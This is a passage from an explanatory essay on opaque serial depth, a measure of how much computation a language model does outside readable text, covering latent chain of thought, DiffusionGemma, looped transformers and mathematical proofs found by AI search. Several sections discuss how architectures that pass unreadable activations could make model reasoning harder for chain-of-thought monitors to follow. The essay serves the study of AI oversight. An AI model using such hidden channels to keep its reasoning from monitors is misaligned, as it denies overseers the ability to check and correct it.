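A transformer passes each token up through a stack of layers. At each layer it can also draw on earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward through the text. Only the token the model has just written returns to the bottom layer. However long the text gets, a result can therefore pass through the stack only once before the model has to write it out as a token.

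Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the model's whole computation as a circuit of connected gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Someone then marks the points that people can read, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no marked points between its ends.

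Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Units in the first layer multiply the input by a weight and apply a function, which takes two steps. Units in the second layer multiply four numbers by weights (one step), add the results in pairs (two steps) and apply the function (one step). The output needs only three steps because it applies no function. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

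If the network runs ten times, with each output serving as the next input, the whole calculation is 90 steps deep. The amount of computation is the same whether or not people can read the outputs, but the opaque serial depth is 9 if they can and 90 if they can't.

Formally, the depth is defined as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, under a size limit that rules out a giant look-up table. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds, each calculated using one particular circuit.

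Google's Gemma 3 1B, for example, has 26 layers. At each position, 22 of them use only the latest 512 tokens, and these have a depth of 169 each. The other four use the whole text, up to about 32,000 tokens, and have a depth of 181 each. Operations at the bottom and top of the stack add 48, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
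| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Longer texts barely raise the bound. Doubling the length adds eight steps for the smallest model, because adding up twice as many numbers in pairs takes just one more round. A chain of thought of ten million tokens uses an enormous amount of test-time compute but barely changes the opaque serial depth, because the reasoning passes through readable text at every token.

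### Feeding hidden states back

With COCONUT, a method from Meta, a model uses the activations from its last layer directly as its next input instead of writing text. If people can't read those activations, each such step adds the depth of a full pass through the model to its opaque serial depth. A model as deep as Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 of these steps would have an opaque serial depth of about 4.5 million.

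Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how depth grows for several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations per token and R the number of unreadable reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | What it passes on unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing that returns to the bottom of the stack | L × (log T + log D) |
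| Recurrent network | A state that moves from token to token within a layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | The last layer's activations, back to the first layer | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Activations saved for later queries | No limit |

In the recurrent network, a path can move to the next token at most T times and up a layer at most L times, so its length is at most T + L. In a latent chain of thought, each step starts again from the bottom layer, so the maximum length grows with T × L.

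A model can also write readable text while passing along activations that people can't read. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the last layer's activations back into the model with each token it writes. Their one-billion-parameter models matched or nearly matched standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and some wrote shorter chains of thought. People can still read the chain of thought, but long calculations no longer have to pass through it.

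### Depth, breadth and planning

Opaque serial depth is a useful measure only if hard tasks need many dependent steps. Complexity theory gives some reason to think they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Planning in such a process is as hard to do in parallel as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. If shallow circuits of reasonable size could do this planning, they could solve every polynomial-time problem, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

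The Nim search program works backwards from the end of a game, which is difficult because each step depends on the results of the one before. A shortcut can remove this chain of steps. For example, computing the nim-sum of 20 heaps takes five rounds of pairing, however long the game would last. The theory covers the hardest cases as problems grow, and it doesn't identify which plans fit into 4,490 steps. Leela's chess network represents moves several turns ahead with only 15 layers.

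A network's depth also puts little limit on how many alternatives it can consider at once. A circuit can score a million candidate plans in parallel and pick the best in 20 further steps, because each round of comparisons halves the number left. With enough units, a network could therefore generate, evaluate and select among many alternatives in a single pass. It would have trouble with a search in which each stage depends on the results of the one before.

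Reasoning with high depth can still be readable. Researchers learned to read the Sokoban network's plans, even though the network carries its activations over from move to move. A bound on depth therefore depends heavily on what the person calculating it accepts as readable.

### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's open model DiffusionGemma shows how large that effect can be. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't. Each list blends the candidate tokens for that position, weighted by their probabilities.

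*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B, the model it was adapted from, which writes one token at a time.

| Model | Points counted as readable | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Every token | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the finished canvas | 608,016 |
| DiffusionGemma | The canvas and blends after every round | 23,571 |

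DiffusionGemma is therefore either 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

The bounds are fairly rough. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The software that calculates the bounds counts a sorting step that such networks use only for efficiency, which probably explains why this model's bound is higher than the 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixtures of experts are shallower than ordinary networks because one they designed had a bound of 4,096, compared with 8,754 for Gemma 3 12B. But their model had 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and they calculated its bound for a text of only 512 tokens.

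To find out whether the blends contain hidden reasoning, Engels and colleagues removed most of each blend's content. They kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

Engels and colleagues then looked at which tokens remained, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens had an obvious role even in the first round. They matched the final token in that position or one within ten places, or were similar in meaning to one of these. This is good evidence that the blends mostly hold guesses about the finished text. But the test is lenient, since a comma passes if the final text has one within ten places. Any hidden reasoning could also be in the tokens that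 failed. Many more tokens failed under the top-eight rule. Most were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried information.

A monitor could predict DiffusionGemma's behaviour about as well as Gemma 4's, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. However, the answers in this test spanned many canvases, and only text passes from one canvas to the next. A model that did all its reasoning within one canvas might be harder to monitor.

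Someone can also read every round without knowing how one led to the next. In one test, the model had to continue a number series similar to the Fibonacci sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In a successful run, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who read only the finished text would not see the digit that the calculation depended on.

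For another prompt, the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. In an early round, it gave roughly equal weight to a response with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer. It dropped the two-digit version and settled on 9, then filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and went back to change the 9 to 8. Keeping two candidates and dropping one is a small search, and it is visible in the intermediate canvases. So far, Engels and colleagues have seen the model search this way only to settle the spacing of its text, not to compare different ideas.

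### Redwood's revised measure

Engels and colleagues could run these tests only on a finished model. Redwood Research wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training, and published one on September 10, 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set it out more fully in November. They replace the judgement about what people can read with a rule about where the outputs come from. A point in the circuit counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

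- The model's initial training taught it to produce human media there, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added outputs that have no human meaning.
- Nobody has redesigned or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as another model's activations.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth regardless of the test results, because its blends never corresponded to human text. A diffusion model that passed only tokens between steps would have a low depth, although Sheffield and colleagues expect its reasoning to be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. They also doubt that methods for decoding activations will keep working as well on larger models, which is one reason not to assign a lower depth when a test succeeds.

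The revised measure also lets each gate apply any function to two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10^26 gates. One gate can now multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply a function, which took three steps before. This and other savings lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures on the two scales are not comparable.

For a standard transformer with L layers, D activations per token and a maximum text length of S, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

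depth ≈ L × (4 log D + log S + 17)

with logarithms to base 2, rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to their detailed count.

On this scale, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if current trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running all of a model's layers twice for each token would double depth immediately.

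Steps that add to a model's depth are not all equally important. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly adjusts 16 numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers, taking about 100 steps each time. These roughly 12,200 steps make up most of the model's depth, but the procedure has no learned parameters and couldn't hold a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth. But they are somewhat concerned by the increase in Kimi-K3, which is unusually deep because it replaces some ordinary attention with a recurrent kind.

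The rule also counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. The measure doesn't account for the fact that text in good English can still leave out what influenced an answer, as the thyroid diagnoses did. Distilling long reasoning into a model's weights doesn't change the measure either, because the layers and the depth stay the same. A low figure therefore guarantees that very long chains of dependent steps go through text, but it doesn't show how much reasoning the model does outside the text.

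In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought, partly because models have become much smarter even when they don't reason in words. Better training can produce that improvement without increasing a model's depth.

### Looped transformers

By late 2026, the design that caused the most public concern was the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. *LoopCD* (2026) describes the research model Huginn as having two ordinary layers, then four that run 32 times, then two more ordinary ones. Its eight distinct layers give it a working depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

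Looping changes what a network stores as well as how deep it is. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues of two models that each applied 24 layers to every token. One had 24 separate layers and the other ran 12 layers twice. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting ordinary text. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that Saunshi and colleagues also found looping much worse for memorization.

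A looped transformer resembles the model in the rule 54 experiment that repeated a short calculation and needed less stored structure. Researchers interpreting the looped transformer have fewer distinct weights to study, but they have no text for its extra passes, whereas the rule 54 model wrote out its intermediate rows.

Kahn (September 2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and offers a guess of three or four loops on that basis. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor,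 GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't connect this with the design. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, though they call the cause unclear.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought but adds hidden computation before the next token, just as a larger model does. He is right in terms of opaque serial depth, since 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 run once. But developers can increase depth more easily by reusing layers. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that Huginn, by contrast, could use 64 loops after very rarely doing so in training. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

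It is not clear that they would gain by doing so. The larger looped models in the forum post's survey use fewer loops than Huginn. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two.

Looping may even make some hidden states easier to read. A model trained with varying numbers of loops must be able to produce a token after any loop, so researchers can decode its state after each one. One commenter on the post tried this with a version of Ouro and found that for more than 95% of tokens, every loop gave the same output. A monitor could focus on the remaining tokens, where extra loops changed the output. Many of those changes affected only the phrasing, and the commenter noted that seeing what had changed did not necessarily explain why.

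## Proofs and programs found by large-scale search

Hidden reasoning matters less when people can check an answer by itself. A reader or a computer can check a proof line by line without knowing how it was found. But a proof can pass every check and still teach its readers nothing, in which case it is only a certificate, a record that lets a mechanical procedure confirm a result. An explanation gives people a reason they can understand and apply to related problems. In Nim, the tables of replies are a certificate, while Bouton's argument about even columns is an explanation.

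### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. Many colourings work for the numbers up to 7,824, but none works up to 7,825.

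Anyone with a computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. The claim about 7,825 is harder to check because it covers all 2^7825 possible colourings, and that number has more than 2,300 digits. The researchers translated the claim into conditions on true-or-false variables, with one variable for each number. Each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. They then gave these conditions to programs called SAT solvers.

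The search went like this:

1. A number that belongs to only one triple can always take whatever colour that triple needs, so the researchers dropped such triples until none were left. This reduced 6,494 numbers to 3,745.
2. Swapping red and blue changes nothing, so they fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples.
3. One solver picked a few influential numbers, tried both colours for each, and so split the problem into a million cases. It then split those again, into billions.
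4. A second solver worked out the consequences of each case. If 3 and 5 are blue, for example, 4 has to be red, which may force the colours of other numbers. Whenever the solver reached a contradiction, it recorded a combination of colours to avoid from then on.

As in chess engines, a better heuristic, here for choosing which numbers to split on, made the search much shorter. The researchers estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the standard settings. They tuned the settings by hand and finished in about 35,000, or two days on 800 processors.

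The solvers write down every combination they rule out, in an order that lets a simpler program confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the solvers themselves. This record takes up almost 200 terabytes, and a 2016 news report about it was titled *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read*. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another group generated the proof again and checked it with a program it had formally proved correct. The check alone took 2,608 processor days. People still have to confirm that the conditions express the original problem, but the program that writes them is only 19 lines long.

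Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file that lists only the splits. Someone who wants to confirm the result can therefore choose between storage and time:

| Starting point | Size | Processor hours to a checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and the solvers | Small programs | About 51,000 |
| The list of splits | 68 gigabytes | About 29,000 |
| The full proof | Almost 200 terabytes | About 16,000 |

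As with logical depth, a longer description saves computation. But none of the three gives a person a reason. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information". In Lamb's *Nature* news story *Maths proof smashes size record*, Kullmann says the solution does not provide an underlying reason why the colouring is impossible, or explore whether the number 7,825 is meaningful.

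The paper does contain the last step of an explanation. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. A school pupil could follow this. To find out why those four numbers always have those colours, however, the pupil would have to go back to the computer search.

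### Whether a shorter reason exists

Heule, in *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, thinks that many problems like this probably have no short proof, and calls the common assumption that they do "stubborn". The triples result may have no proof shorter than a terabyte. Heule also argues that facts are worth having even without understanding. If an automatic proof shows that one design for a critical system is safe, and no method can show the same for a rival design, engineers should choose the first even if they don't know why it is safe.

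In an earlier case, by contrast, a theoretical proof followed the one found by computer. The Erdős discrepancy problem asks whether, for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s and any limit, there is some d for which adding up every d-th term (every second, say, or every third) gives a running total beyond that limit. In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver to settle the question for a limit of 2, with a 13-gigabyte proof. A year later the mathematician Terence Tao proved the general statement by theory, which Lamb calls "a much more satisfying resolution".

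The 13-gigabyte computer proof shows that every sequence goes past the limit of 2 by its 1,161st term. Tao's argument, which he did not reach by shortening that file, explains why every limit eventually fails, but it doesn't explain the number 1,161. A theorist may one day explain why some turning point has to exist for Pythagorean triples, but the case-by-case search may still be the only explanation for why it falls at 7,825.

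### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A search is more likely to return something readable if its candidates are short programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), searches for programs of this kind. A language model writes variations on a short program, and a second program runs each one and scores its output. The highest-scoring variations go back to the language model as examples for the next round.

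One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large cap sets. These are sets of points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line (lines wrap around the edges of the grid). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A list of the points would be enough to verify the result, but FunSearch also returned the code that builds them.

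Reading such code gave the researchers an idea they could use on a harder case. While studying a program for a related construction, they noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates in the same way. The set it built stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made larger dimensions feasible. The result slightly raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow, from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202.

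AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, applies the method to larger programs. One of its products helps Google decide which machine should run a new job. If the job needs a share a of a machine's free processing capacity and a share b of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(a + b + a/b + b/a)

AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for programs, found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine scores −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and higher scores are better. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3, while one where it would take 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. The last two terms penalise imbalance, and an engineer can see why that helps, since a machine that has run out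 of memory can't use its remaining processors. According to AlphaEvolve's developers, the rule recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. They preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers can read and debug it, so in this case the result of a search is easier to understand than a learned heuristic would be.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is much less readable. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed since 1969. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program for this task, and that program produced a table of coefficients. Anyone can verify the table by algebra, but it doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon reorganised it into an equivalent method that doesn't need complex numbers. Their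 version is more widely usable, but it doesn't explain the 48 either.

Searching over short programs can succeed only if one of them produces a good answer in reasonable time. If Heule is right about the triples problem, no search of this kind would turn its proof into a page of code.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

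OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search in which some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a blowup. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed the most useful findings between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

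The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem, which would take more than 3,000 years to read full-time, but the resulting paper is 166 pages long. Readers can ignore everything the agents tried and abandoned, because proving a blowup requires only one flow that blows up. By contrast, the proof in the triples problem has to cover the dead ends, because it must show that every colouring fails. The length of a search is therefore a poor guide to how long its explanation has to be.

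Experts could describe the general strategy on the first day, mainly because humans had devised part of it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one that blows up, but the force they needed was not smooth. The AI-assisted work overcame that obstacle. OpenAI describes its own solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti". The large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

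About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released AI-assisted proofs for related equations, including those for fluids without viscosity. Tao (2026) outlined their method in a social media post. Small, rapidly varying waves grow by drawing on the slower flow around them, until they take over and the next round begins. Tao had learned this from Buckmaster over the phone, but OpenAI's proof had no author who could explain it in the same way.

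Two weeks later, mathematicians had made little progress in understanding OpenAI's paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show where else the idea might apply. He thinks the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

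In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain the disappointment by distinguishing a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the statement is true. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could construct a very complicated proof without understanding some of its ideas. They argue that OpenAI had supplied an answer but not yet a solution. The word "solution" matters less than what mathematicians wanted from the problem. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had pointed out that a blowup would hardly change weather forecasting, and worried that an AI proof might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

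Someone could also understand this proof completely and know nothing about why the agents found it. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes understanding what AI systems discover from understanding what happens inside them. Understanding the discovery is enough for the mathematics, but not for predicting what the same agents would do on another task.

### The Unique Games proof

Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If a perfect colouring exists, it is easy to find, because choosing the colour of one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, proposed in 2002, is about networks where the best colouring satisfies almost every rule, say 99% of them. It implies that, with enough colours available, finding a colouring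 that satisfies even 1% of the rules is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, along with hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it or almost any of the other results.

He quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Within hours she had found what was new in OpenAI's proof. Proofs in this area encode short messages in a long, redundant code and use a test that checks only a few positions. OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and is unlike the two codes specialists would expect. She could not yet say why it worked, and thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

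She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the test is guaranteed to accept and reject, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper, which never stated the guarantees in one place.

Human mathematicians had been close behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof reached Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer and two students published a 95-page proof of a weaker statement three days later, using a new code of their own. They noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not, which suggests that competition with AI can make human proofs harder to read too.

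Huxiu also reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts and corrected 14 the next day because of sign errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, marks which results have Lean versions, since many don't. If nobody can read a long manuscript and no computer has checked it, readers have neither a certificate that the result is correct nor an explanation of why it holds.

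### Rewriting the proofs

By November, people had made some progress in turning AI proofs into readable mathematics. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results, all of which have Lean proofs, by how well "digested" they were.

| Result | What people could read on November 20 |
|---|---|
| Blowup without viscosity or an outside force | A human-readable proof |
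| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | A paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Nothing besides an enormous Lean file |

OpenAI's agents had already settled the first of these questions in September. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu produced the readable proof about ten weeks later with heavy AI assistance, though it may not be a rewrite of the agents' argument.

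The second result extends what was known about Navier–Stokes. Scientific American had reported in September that it was unclear whether the earlier method could work without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster instead took a route that specialists had expected to lead to a proof. They calculated an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Because the route was familiar, Tao could state the strategy immediately, even though the paper was in poor shape.

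The third result is a far-reaching extension of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge obtained it with an internal AI model. Readers had to extract the proof strategy from the Lean file, and on a first look, it seemed to draw on much of modern number theory. Tao expected extracting it to take some time, but noted that readers could at least ask a human author.

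The most encouraging case is an older one from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The magazine also reports that Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument for another of Alpöge's results.

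These cases suggest that experts can often compress the product of a long search when it builds on ideas they already have. Doing so also takes time, and in a post collected on Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler doubts that there are enough experts to check and shorten hundreds of long papers. OpenAI has started to recruit explainers directly. When its system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another central conjecture about hard problems, OpenAI asked three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis, to lead the work of checking, studying and explaining the proof. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, by 杨 (2026), names them as Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams.

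AI may do much of this work itself. An anonymous mathematician, also on Planet Musings, says that ChatGPT has been doing "a phenomenal job" of explaining proofs step by step for more than a year. Carter wants developers to build systems designed to explain discoveries. Mathematics suits such systems unusually well because Lean can check every shortened proof, as long as someone confirms that the formal statement is the intended one. No program can check a reader's understanding in the same way. When mathematicians improved the unit-distance result, they gave better evidence that they understood the proof than a shorter text would have.
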